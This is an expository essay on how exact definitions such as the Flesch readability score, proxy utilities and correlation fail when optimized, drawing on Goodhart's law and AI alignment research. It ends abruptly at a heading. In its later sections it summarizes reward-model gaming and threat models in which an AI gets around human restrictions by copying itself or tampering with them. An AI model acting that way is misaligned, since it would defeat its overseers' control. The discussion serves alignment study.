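# Definitions that describe a concept well but fail as goals for an optimizer

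## What explication is and how optimizing a definition differs from applying it

Explication is the replacement of an inexact concept with an exact one that can take its place for a stated purpose. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the term this sense and set out the method in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), though scientists and officials had long practised it without the name. For example, a thermometer reading can replace "warm", and an income threshold can replace "poor". People usually test such a replacement on cases they already know and adopt it if it sorts them correctly.

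Checking a definition against known cases is a fair test if people will only apply the definition to the cases they happen to meet, but it is a much weaker test once the definition becomes a goal. Designers of AI systems, like managers and legislators before them, take a measure of something good and have an agent look for the option that scores highest. That option may resemble none of the cases used to check the definition, and it can be worthless by the standard of the concept that the definition replaced.

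### Carnap's method

Carnap called the concept that needs replacing the explicandum, and the exact concept that replaces it the explicatum (plural explicata). The explicator first makes clear, in informal terms, which use of a word is at issue, mostly by listing cases where the concept plainly applies and cases where it plainly does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* gives the example of the logician Alfred Tarski, who explicated "true" as it occurs in "true sentence" but not in "true friend". The explicator then lays down exact rules for the new concept, often as a definition or a formula. Because the explicandum is vague, no explicatum is uniquely correct. Several may be more or less adequate, and Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, stresses that one has to judge their adequacy by the role the new concept will play in a theory.

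Carnap named four requirements for an explicatum. Similarity means that one can use the explicatum "in most cases in which the explicandum has so far been used". Exactness means that the rules for its use are explicit enough to fit it into a connected system of scientific concepts. Fruitfulness means that it figures in many general statements, which are laws in an empirical science and theorems in logic. Simplicity matters only when choosing between candidates that do about equally well on the other three. All four are matters of degree, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap did not offer the list as exhaustive.

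Carnap's best-known example is "fish". In the everyday sense he had in mind, the word covers animals that live in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, which Carnap called "piscis". It covers only cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life, so it excludes whales and seals. Carnap remarked that zoologists could have defined an equally exact concept that included whales, but never considered it because animals in the narrower class share far more properties and so support far more generalizations. Brun notes that a fishmonger has no reason to adopt the narrower concept.

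Carnap was therefore relaxed about disagreement between the old concept and the new one. Suppose a person enters the same moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and then from the cold outside. The room feels warmer the second time, though the thermometer shows no change. People have learned to trust the thermometer here rather than conclude that temperature is a bad explicatum for "warmer". A mismatch counts against an explicatum only if people reject the new classification after examining it. They examined and accepted the new classifications of whales and heated rooms, but an optimizer can produce mismatches that nobody has examined yet.

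Carnap also distinguished classificatory concepts ("warm") from comparative ones ("warmer") and quantitative ones (temperature). He thought quantitative concepts were the most effective in science, and they are also the easiest for an agent to try to maximize. An animal either is a piscis or is not, and no one breeds animals to make them more piscis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* offers the International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition of "planet", which excluded Pluto, as a simple and largely unproblematic explication. That definition is safe for a similar reason, since astronomers apply it to bodies they find in the sky and nobody makes bodies to satisfy it.

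### Two tests for a definition

The ordinary cases are the familiar cases on which people check an explicatum. The search space is the set of options that an optimizer can reach, and it is usually far larger. The explicatum assigns each option x a score e(x), and V(x) is how well x satisfies the informal concept, as far as people can judge. Two properties of e need separate names.

- The explicatum e is *descriptively adequate* if it agrees with the informal concept on ordinary cases. For a score, this means that the cases which people judge to have more of the quality mostly score higher.
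- The explicatum e is *robust under optimization* if the options that maximize e over the whole search space also do well by the informal concept. The amount by which such an option falls short of the best available V is the *regret*.

Nobody has a formula for V. If anyone could write one down, there would be little need for e. In practice, people find out how well an option does by V when they see it and react to it. For the winner of a search, that happens after the search has finished.

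A definition can describe a concept well and still fail when it is optimized. Suppose a definition is used to score a million options, and the scores are right for all except ten worthless options, which get the highest scores. A person who checks a thousand options at random has about a 99 per cent chance of seeing none of the ten and concluding that the definition is nearly perfect. A search for the highest score returns one of the ten every time. Real checks are usually weaker than this one, because people test the cases they know instead of sampling at random from everything possible.

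Every score equals V plus some error, positive or negative. Checking typical cases measures how large the error typically is. A search selects for high scores, and a large positive error raises a score as much as an equally large increase in V. Rare overestimates that barely change an average can therefore determine which option a search selects.

A definition can also be a good goal but a useless description, as with a score that puts the best option first and ranks the rest at random. How robust a score is always depends on the search space. An editor who uses a crude score to choose among three honest drafts runs little risk, while a program that can output any string of characters may do badly with the same score. Formal models can be used to state conditions under which failure is certain, but the example below needs only a formula with two averages.

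### The Flesch Reading Ease formula

Rudolf Flesch, an advocate of plain English, developed a measure of how easy a text is to read in the 1940s. It is still in wide use, and Microsoft Word includes it. The explicandum is "easy to read", and the explicatum is this score:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores indicate easier text. Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, trace the score to 376 graded reading passages for schoolchildren, each with eight comprehension questions. Flesch looked for text statistics that would predict the grade at which children answered at least three quarters of the questions correctly.

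The formula does rather well on ordinary cases. Flesch's handbook, *How to Write Plain English*, lists average scores for random samples of familiar reading matter: 92 for comics, 65 for Reader's Digest, 52 for Time, 32 for the Harvard Law Review, 10 for a standard car insurance policy and minus 6 for the US Internal Revenue Code. Few readers would dispute that order. The formula leaves out subject matter and layout, but it is a respectable rough explicatum of readability in published English.

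Now take an ordinary paragraph of the sort that an insurer might send out:

> Your policy covers damage from storms and burst pipes, but not from floods. You have thirty days to make a claim by calling the number on your card. An inspector will visit the property and estimate the cost of repairs.

The passage has 45 words in 3 sentences, or 15 words per sentence, and 62 syllables, or about 1.378 per word. Its score is 206.835 − 15.225 − 116.56 = 75.05. On Flesch's scale, that is suitable for a seventh grader, which seems about right.

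Suppose next that an optimizer may alter the text in any way. The formula doesn't include word order, so shuffling the 45 words and leaving the full stops in place destroys the meaning without changing the score. Putting a full stop after every word cuts the average sentence to one word and adds more than 14 points. Any further gain has to come from using words with fewer syllables. A sentence has at least one word and a word has at least one syllable, so neither average can fall below 1, and the highest possible score is 206.835 − 1.015 − 84.6 = 121.22. A text reaches this score exactly when every sentence is a single one-syllable word.

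| Text | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer's paragraph | 15 | 1.378 | 75.05 |
| The same words in random order | 15 | 1.378 | 75.05 |
| The same words, each with its own full stop | 1 | 1.378 | 89.26 |
| "Soap. Of. Blue. Ran. If." | 1 | 1 | 121.22 |

Some texts at the maximum mean something ("Stop. Wait. Go."), but the formula gives them the same score as the nonsense, which is vastly more common, and none of them could tell a policyholder what to do about a burst pipe. Even "Dogs bark." scores only about 120.2, which is below the maximum. The regret is close to total because the search space contains clear and useful notices, and maximizing the score rules out all of them.

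Flesch's counting rules define a sentence as a full unit of speech, so a person counting by hand could refuse to count "Of." as one. Much of the original explicatum therefore lay in the human counter's judgment, which a program that looks for full stops leaves out. But the formula fails even with that judgment. "Eat. Run. Nap. Sit." consists of complete commands and scores 121.22, but it is no better as an insurance notice.

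Flesch meant writers to use the score as a target. He told them to shorten words and sentences until they reached the number they wanted, and even to "sprinkle periods over your piece of writing". The advice is harmless for the writers he had in mind, because they are still trying to convey something and will discard any revision that ruins the sense. Microsoft's *About Flesch Kincaid Readability and level statistics* recommends a score between 60 and 70 for most documents, which removes the incentive to aim for the maximum of 121.22. But a target range does little on its own to prevent bad writing, since shuffled prose can score within it as easily as good prose.

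Nonsense made of single words is an extreme case, but experiments by Tanprasert and Kauchak suggest that much milder interference is enough to spoil the measure. They studied the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, a close relative of the Reading Ease score that uses the same two averages with different weights and gives easier text a lower number. Researchers had been using it to evaluate programs that simplify text automatically. Tanprasert and Kauchak tampered with the output of several such programs. Inserting a full stop at a random place in every sentence lowered one neural system's grade from 5.02 to 1.42, and also replacing the longest word in each sentence with "the" lowered it to 0.16. Damaging only a tenth of the sentences was enough to give this system the best grade level of those compared, which it had not had before. Of two other standard metrics, which compare a text with simplifications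 by people, one dropped slightly and the other hardly changed.

Their explanation is that human writers always wrote the passages used to develop the formulas, so the developers could assume the text was mostly free of errors. That assumption doesn't hold for a program's output. A program that tends to split sentences will also get better grades even if no one set out to game the formulas, whether or not its sentences are easier to follow. *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, a 2023 paper on the same kind of software, cites several studies that found only a low correlation between such automatic scores and human judgments of simplicity.

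### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Cases like this one are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 he wrote, about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its more familiar wording in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In this literature, a measure that someone optimizes in place of what they value is called a proxy. An explicatum that serves as a goal is one kind of proxy.

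The slogan form of Goodhart's law does not explain why the measure goes bad. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

*Regressional* Goodhart arises because selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so options with very high scores tend to have positive noise. If goal and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, then when an option scores ten points above average, five of those points come from noise, on average. *New paper* (2018), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of basketball, where height helps, but a random seven-footer would probably not play as well as a star who is six feet three. Every imperfect proxy has this effect.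 In the simple model it is fairly benign, because harder selection still brings more of the goal, though less than the score suggests.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy takes values so extreme that its ordinary relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. A simplified formula may omit terms that are negligible in the observed range but large outside it, or the underlying process may change beyond some boundary, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can register.

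*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on the proxy, or on something along the path between the proxy and the goal, and breaks the connection that made the proxy informative. For example, a teacher who alters the marks on a test raises the scores without teaching the students anything.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with different aims exploits someone's reliance on the proxy. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, that the British in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

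The Flesch example is mainly an extremal failure. The formula summarizes a pattern in texts by competent writers, where short words and short sentences usually go with easy reading. Hardly any such texts score 121.22, and the pattern doesn't apply to the other texts that do. The example is also a causal failure, most visibly in the random full stops. Writers with simple things to say tend to write short sentences, but chopping up a long sentence does not make its content simpler. Regressional error, which is always present, could explain why a top-scoring text is somewhat harder to read than its score implies, but not why it is gibberish.

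Whether the failure is also adversarial depends on who does the searching. Florida requires insurance policies to score at least 45 on a readability formula. An insurer that preferred its customers not to understand the exclusions could meet that requirement with short, confusing sentences, and the regulator would then face an opponent as well as a bad formula. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that the variants often occur together. The distinction still matters when repairing a definition, because a better fit to ordinary texts would reduce the noise but do little about strings of words that no writer has ever produced.

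## A formal model in which a partial definition of value must fail

The Flesch formula leaves out meaning, and a search for the highest score destroys it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a model in which every definition that leaves something out has this problem, however well it handles the rest. The paper considers a designer who gives an AI system an incomplete objective. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth (2026), applies the model to simplified measures in general, such as test scores for education or GDP for welfare. Neth accepts the model's basic theorem but thinks Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell chose the wrong condition to explain when optimization does harm, and he proposes two others.

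### Features, costs and a proxy

In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers called features. Each feature measures something that affects how good the world is, such as the amount of happiness or beauty in it, and has a lower bound. Every state has a cost. A state is feasible if its cost is within a fixed limit and no feature is below its bound.

Each state has a true utility, which depends on all the features and corresponds to V in the previous section, and a proxy score, which depends on only some of them. The proxy is the explicatum, and the features it leaves out are the unmentioned features. More of any feature increases true utility and cost, and more of a mentioned feature also increases the proxy score. True utility, cost and the proxy are all continuous functions. Optimization is any process that moves the state towards the highest proxy score that a feasible state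 can have, whatever route it takes.

The basic theorem is that when such a process settles on a state, every unmentioned feature is at its lower bound. To prove it, suppose a state has the highest feasible proxy score but some unmentioned feature k is still above its lower bound.

1. Lower k very slightly, so that it stays above its bound. The proxy does not depend on k, so the proxy score is the same as before.
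2. Cost falls whenever a feature falls, so the new state is strictly within the cost limit.
3. Cost is continuous, so there is now room to raise some mentioned feature a little without going over the limit.
4. Raising a mentioned feature raises the proxy score.

The new state is feasible and scores higher than the supposed maximum, which is a contradiction. So no unmentioned feature can be above its bound.

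In the Flesch case, a few meaningful texts ("Stop. Wait. Go.") tied with nonsense for the top score. Such ties can't happen in this model, because whatever the proxy leaves out uses some of the budget, and the optimizer can always score higher by moving that budget to something the proxy measures.

Neth points out that the proof does not require true utility to increase with the mentioned features. Suppose someone values only x but optimizes y because x and y have been correlated in the past. The theorem still applies, and x ends at its lower bound.

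### A worked example

Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below 0. True utility is x + y. A state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20, so adding one unit to a feature doubles its term in the sum. True utility is highest when 2^x = 2^y = 10, which gives x = y ≈ 3.32 and a true utility of 6.64.

Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Maximizing it drives y to 0, which still uses 2^0 = 1 unit and leaves 19 for happiness. This gives x ≈ 4.25, so the total value is also about 4.25.

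Whether maximizing the proxy lowers value depends on the starting point. It loses 1.75 from (3, 3), which is worth 6, but gains 0.25 from (2, 2), which is worth 4. Value may also rise before it falls. The table follows one possible route from (3, 3), on which the optimizer first uses the unused budget to increase happiness and then trades beauty for more happiness.

| State (x, y) | Proxy score | True utility |
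|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| (3.58, 3) | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| (4, 2) | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| (4.17, 1) | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The proxy score rises at every step, but the trades get steadily worse. By the end, the optimizer gives up one unit of beauty for less than a tenth of a unit of happiness.

In a larger example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a system that recommends content to users. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the lower bounds are 0, optimizing a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement leads to about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.14. In their simulation, which starts from a ranking with plenty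 of diversity and well-being, true utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting level. The same happens when the proxy includes any other pair of attributes.

### When the loss has no limit

The losses in these examples are modest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition under which losses could be arbitrarily large, and Neth calls the condition they found Compactness. For any level of true utility, the set of states that are at least that good and within the cost limit, ignoring the lower bounds, must be compact. In ordinary space, this means that the set includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, a state pushed far enough in any direction either exceeds the cost limit or becomes bad. Diminishing returns tend to make this true.

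Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee of unlimited harm. Under it, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings true utility down to any chosen level, as long as the lower bound of a feature the proxy omits is low enough. Neth's example satisfies Compactness, and happiness in it can never exceed 4.32, even if beauty uses no resources. If the lower bound for beauty were −10 instead of 0, maximizing happiness would lead to a state worth about −5.7. With a bound of −1,000, the state would be worth about −996.

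Neth also gives an example without Compactness. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Each unit of x that the optimizer gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. Driving x to its lower bound therefore maximizes true utility, and the incomplete definition is a perfect goal. So the basic theorem alone can't show that incomplete definitions are bad goals. Showing that also requires a reason to think it is bad for the unmentioned features to be at their bounds.

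Neth's first objection is that Compactness is too weak to be that reason, because the guarantee depends on low enough bounds, and real bounds may not be low enough. In his example, someone who starts from (2, 2) ends up better off even though Compactness holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves state that the bounds must be low enough, so Neth is disputing what the theorem explains, not its proof.

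He also objects that Compactness is too strong, since no utility function with a worst possible level can satisfy it. Every feasible state is at least as good as that level, and the feasible states stretch to infinity because lowering a feature never makes a state infeasible. For example, an S-shaped function of x + y that always lies between 0 and 1 ranks all states just as x + y does, so the same states are best and the proxy leads to the same corner, but the new function violates Compactness. Since whether Compactness holds depends on the numbers assigned to the same ranking, the condition probably doesn't capture why the proxy fails.

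### Two conditions about balance

Neth's own conditions concern what good states look like. One of them, *Minimal Balance*, holds if at least one unmentioned feature is above its lower bound in every feasible state where true utility is highest. Maximizing the proxy drives every unmentioned feature to its lower bound, so under Minimal Balance the proxy's optimum is never a true optimum. Neth compares the features to parties bargaining over a fixed budget, where the proxy represents only some of the parties. A fair settlement would probably not leave all the unrepresented parties with nothing.

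Given the basic theorem, Minimal Balance is close to the conclusion it supports. It is useful because people can judge it without knowing much about true utility. They only need an opinion about the best states, not a ranking of the others.

Maximizing the proxy can do worse than fall short of the best possible world. It leaves people worse off than doing nothing if the starting state meets a stronger condition, *Actual Balance*. This condition holds if some unmentioned feature starts above its bound and every feasible state with that feature at its bound is worse than the starting state. In the example, the best state without any beauty is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, and fails at (2, 2), which is worth 4. The condition depends only on how states rank from worse to better, so the S-shaped function doesn't affect it.

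Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world as it is seems at least somewhat well-rounded. He gives the example of a university department that counts publications. The department might do well to publish many more papers that are each slightly less significant, but no number of papers would make up for having no significance at all. The argument is weaker where the starting point is poor, because pursuing a goal that would be disastrous for a decent institution could still improve a very bad one.

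Minimal Balance makes the *ideal proxy loss* positive. This loss, which the previous section called regret, is the true utility of the best feasible state minus that of the state where the proxy is highest. In the example it is 2.40 regardless of the starting state. Actual Balance makes the *actual proxy loss* positive. This loss is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the proxy's optimum. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). The ideal loss is also the most utility worth giving up to find and maximize true utility instead of the proxy. Both measures subtract one utility from another, so a ranking of states is not enough to compute them.

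### Neth's three mitigations

Under these conditions, anyone who wants to apply decision theory must choose between a utility function that captures everything of value but is too complicated to write down and one that is simple enough to write down but can fail in this way. Neth compares this dilemma to an objection that the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised to Carnap's work on inductive logic. Goodman pointed out that Carnap's system gave sensible results only if one had already chosen the right basic predicates, and Carnap agreed that this choice needed a separate theory. Neth considers three ways out of the dilemma and finds all of them limited.

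Neth argues that requiring an optimizer to have coherent preferences does not remove the need to define value. Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions of coherence, such as preferring a to c if they prefer a to b and b to c, chooses as if maximizing some utility function. But coherence does not restrict which function it is. The optimizer in Neth's example that cares only about happiness is perfectly coherent, and an AI system that kills everyone could be too. Having the system learn people's preferences is no easier than constructing a proxy, because under suitable assumptions it amounts to learning their utility function.

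One remedy is to change the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature as the true utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the cost of that increase. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, beauty is four times as sensitive as happiness, because happiness costs four times as much to increase. Replacing the proxy x with y at that point would move the state back towards the optimum, but the designer would have to intervene again before it went too far the other way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, with more features, the state converges to the true optimum if the designer keeps updating the proxy to cover the most and least sensitive features and the optimizer leaves the others unchanged.

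Neth thinks the broad lesson is right but that the proof assumes too much. The designer must be able to measure any feature when its turn comes, and must know the sensitivities, which requires knowledge of true utility. The optimizer must hold features constant that perhaps nobody can measure. Someone who could do all this would have little reason to use a proxy. The result also relies on Compactness.

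*Stop when things get worse.* People only need to notice whether true utility is rising or falling. When utility starts to fall, they halt the optimization and look for a better proxy. On the route in the table, they would stop shortly after (3.58, 3), within 0.06 of the best possible result. If the optimizer instead began by giving up beauty, they would stop almost at once with nothing gained. Neth considers this remedy plausible in public policy, but notes that a decline is hard to notice when it involves unmeasured features or takes years to appear, and that something other than the optimization may have caused it. An AI system would also have to let people switch it off.

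The last two remedies both rely on people judging intermediate states, which they can do only if the optimizer moves gradually. A program that searches a million texts and returns only the highest-scoring one leaves people no intermediate states to judge.

### Errors with heavy tails

In the model so far, the proxy fails because mentioned and unmentioned features compete for the same budget. A score can also fail without this competition if its errors are random but occasionally enormous. If the score is V + X, where V is value and X is the error, then the value of options selected for very high scores depends on the tail of X, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

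If V and X are independent and both standard normal, half of any score is error on average, as in the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, so an option with a score of 6 has an expected value of 3. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain this by how fast the normal distribution falls off. A value of 3 and an error of 3 are about 8,000 times as likely as a value of 0 and an error of 6. High scores therefore tend to be split between value and error.

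If the error is heavy-tailed instead, strict selection returns options whose value is barely above the average of 0. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a level falls more slowly than any exponential function. One huge deviation is then more likely than two moderate ones. Suppose that the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ (for x of at least 1), while value is still standard normal. The error exceeds 20 in one option out of 8,000, while value exceeds 20 in fewer than one out of 10^88. An option that scores above 20 therefore almost certainly does so because of the error, and its expected value is only about 0.15. For scores above 100, the expected value is about 0.03, compared with about 50 if the error were standard normal.

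Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results for independent value and error. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense) and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of value, the expected value of the selected options returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the probability of large errors falls faster than any exponential and value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit. The paper is mainly about a common safeguard, penalizing a language model for straying too far from how it behaved before training on the score. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no penalty and still be no more useful than before.

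A commenter on the 2023 post objected that "catastrophic" is a strong word for returning to the average. Under independence, selecting for a high score is never worse than choosing at random. The reply was that the term alludes to "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning, and that a random outcome might be terrible if a very capable system produced it.

These results bear directly on checking a definition against ordinary cases, where a high correlation between score and judgment usually counts as success. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) calculate how selective one can safely be when the errors follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution like the one above. Their rough rule is to select at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation across all options. With a correlation of 0.9, one can pick roughly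 the top half, and with 0.99, the top 14 per cent. Picking the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule can be far too cautious. In one of their examples, value also follows a power law, with a thinner tail than the error. The rule sets the limit at the top one in 256, but the decline begins only around the top one in four million.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The measure used to choose the program underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidates, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but the candidate with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best candidate scored 56,539. They consider the simulation suggestive rather than compelling evidence.

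### Errors that depend on value

Most of these results assume that error is independent of value, which is rarely realistic. Without that assumption, the outcome can be much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value, so checking typical errors would reveal no problem. Only the tail of the error distribution varies with value, and it is heaviest for the worst options. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the selected options falls without limit.

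Light tails don't guarantee safety either. A comment under the 2023 post gives a counterexample in which value is standard normal and the score is exactly right for every option more than one unit from the average. The mediocre options in between have normally distributed errors with a variance of 4. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options, because only they can be overestimated, and the expected value can't rise above 1 however strict the selection is. If every option had errors of that size, the expected value would grow without limit, so making the score more accurate for the best options has made it a worse goal.

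Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically. When value and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, each extra point of score adds, on average, (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) points of value. They assume that value varies more than error, which keeps this fraction positive. They call the result benign because value keeps rising even as its correlation with the score fades away among top scorers. If error varies more than value, the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, and selecting for the score lowers value even though neither value nor error has a heavy tail.

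Thomas and Kwa also examine a case with power-law errors in which large errors tend to accompany low value. Value can't go below 0 in this case, and strict selection drives it to 0. It falls faster when the tail of the error is lighter, the reverse of what one would expect from the independent case. So the advice they draw from their results, to use a score with light-tailed errors, isn't enough without knowing which options the errors favour.

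Kwa and colleagues provide a little evidence about the tails of real scores. They examined reward models, which are programs trained on human ratings to score a language model's answers. For one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, the scores of 16,000 texts written by a chat model were approximately normally distributed. The distribution of scores for random strings was harder to classify, and a deliberate search for high-scoring strings found only modest scores. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors are probably light-tailed but unlikely to be independent of value. This is reassuring about one mechanism in small models from 2023, but we don't know what a more powerful search would find.

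### What such models leave out

The basic theorem assumes that raising any feature always uses some of the budget. A commenter on the 2023 post complained that this rules out simple improvements in efficiency, such as sleeping in a bed instead of on the floor. The model does allow some slack, since both features can rise from (2, 2), but it does not allow an unmentioned feature to help produce a mentioned one. Lowering a feature always frees some budget, so a school in the model could reduce its pupils' health to the minimum without making any level of test scores harder to reach. But real children do badly in tests when they are sick, so a school that cared only about scores would still want them fairly healthy. The theorem is therefore most convincing for features that contribute nothing to the measure.

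Neth lists other gaps in the model. It doesn't cover proxies that include every feature but weight them wrongly, and it has no other agents who might exploit the proxy. Its results also concern only where optimization ends, not how long it takes to do harm. The value-plus-error model does give results for a limited amount of selection, but it treats the proxy's error as random noise, and a score that fails because the search has entered a new domain doesn't behave that way. A reviewer of the 2023 post remarked that smiling faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but not in a world full of lifelike dummies.

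Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, argue that simple models are especially unsuited to testing the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether the claim is true, but ask what a model must contain to test the usual argument for it. They give the analogy of a dispute over whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, which a model with a stationary Moon can't settle, however exact it is otherwise.

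By their account, the model must not include happiness and harm as basic terms, because part of the argument is that people can't define such things precisely. The agent must be able to take apart almost anything for resources, and some outcomes must represent extinction. The agent must also have some way around the restrictions people place on it, such as persuading others to act for it, copying itself or tampering with the restrictions.

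Neth's example fails the first of these requirements, since happiness is simply the number x, and it doesn't meet the others either. Adding them would make the model more realistic, but each one would make it harder to find the best strategy and prove that it is the best, as the four-step proof did for the simple model. None of the environments that Kovarik and colleagues use to illustrate their conditions is simple enough for such a proof. So neither the fall from 6 to 4.25 nor its small size is evidence about whether optimizing an incomplete definition would end in extinction. Experiments might not be a safe way to find out, because they could require building the systems whose danger is in question. Kovarik and colleagues leave open the possibility of dividing the problem into parts that are simple enough to analyse separately.

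## Correlation and mutual information as definitions of a leak

The definitions of readability and value discussed so far fail once an optimizer pushes them hard enough. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth (2022) argues that such failures are not inevitable. His counterexample involves a secure device whose circuits give off a faint radio signal, which an adversary may record. Engineers design the device so that the radio signal has zero correlation with its internal signals, but an adversary later uses fourth-order statistics to learn about the internal signals anyway. Wentworth argues that if the engineers had achieved zero mutual information instead, nothing the adversary computed would have helped.

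Zero correlation and zero mutual information are two precise definitions of the everyday idea that the radio signal reveals nothing about the secret. The optimizer is the adversary, who searches all possible ways of analysing the recording for one that reveals the secret.

### The two measures

Let X be the secret internal signal and Y the leaked one. With E for an average and σ for a standard deviation, their correlation is

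ρ(X, Y) = (E[XY] − E[X] E[Y]) / (σ_X σ_Y)

Correlation lies between −1 and 1. It is −1 or 1 when one signal is an exact linear function of the other, and 0 when the best straight line for predicting one from the other is flat.

Mutual information comes from the work of Claude Shannon, who founded information theory at Bell Labs in the 1940s. It starts from the entropy of a signal, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which is the average number of bits that the most efficient code needs to communicate X. If the receiver already knows Y, the sender needs only H(X | Y) bits on average. Mutual information is the saving:

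I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Mutual information is zero if and only if X and Y are independent. It therefore captures every kind of dependence, while covariance, the numerator of the correlation formula, captures only second-order dependence, as the Scholarpedia article *Mutual information* points out.

Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the device leaks Y = X². For these values XY = X³ = X, so X and XY both average 0, and the correlation between X and Y is 0. But the leak is serious. Someone who sees Y learns whether X is 0, which raises their chance of guessing X correctly from 1/3 to 2/3.

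Mutual information detects this dependence. The entropy of X is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. When Y is 0, no uncertainty about X remains. When Y is 1, which happens with probability 2/3, X is equally likely to be −1 or 1, so one bit of uncertainty remains. H(X | Y) is therefore 2/3 of a bit, and the mutual information is 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits.

| Secret | What the adversary has | Correlation | Mutual information |
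|---|---|---|---|
| X | X² | 0 | 0.918 bits |
| X² | X | 0 | 0.918 bits |
| X² | X, after squaring it | 1 | 0.918 bits |
| X | X with a random sign | 0 | 0.918 bits |

In the second row, the secret is X² and the leaked recording is X. The adversary can learn the secret exactly by squaring the recording, which raises the correlation from 0 to 1. The mutual information is 0.918 bits both before and after squaring, which is the secret's entire entropy.

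The leak in the last row takes fourth-order statistics to detect. The device radiates a copy of X but flips its sign at random. The averages of XY, X²Y and XY² are all 0, as they would be if the signals were independent. The dependence first appears in a product of four factors, X²Y², which averages 2/3 instead of the 4/9 it would average for independent signals.

### Why zero mutual information holds

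When two signals X and Y are independent, seeing Y does not change the probability of any value of X. An adversary who analyses Y can therefore guess X no better than they could without a recording.

The more general data processing inequality also covers imperfect designs. Let Z be anything the adversary computes from Y, possibly using random numbers of their own. Then I(X; Z) can't exceed I(X; Y). The proof uses conditional mutual information, I(X; Z | Y), which is the information Z adds about X for someone who already knows Y.

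1. Y and Z together provide the same information about X in whichever order one learns them, so I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z).
2. The adversary computed Z from Y without access to X, so Z adds nothing for someone who knows Y, and I(X; Z | Y) = 0.
3. Hence I(X; Z) = I(X; Y) − I(X; Y | Z). Conditional mutual information is never negative, so I(X; Z) is at most I(X; Y).

The adversary can use any program, and the inequality covers all of them. Zero correlation gives no such guarantee, as squaring the recording showed. The engineers could also require zero correlation between X² and Y, between X and sin Y, and so on. Requiring this for every function of X and every function of Y would mean requiring independence, which is equivalent to zero mutual information.

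### True Names

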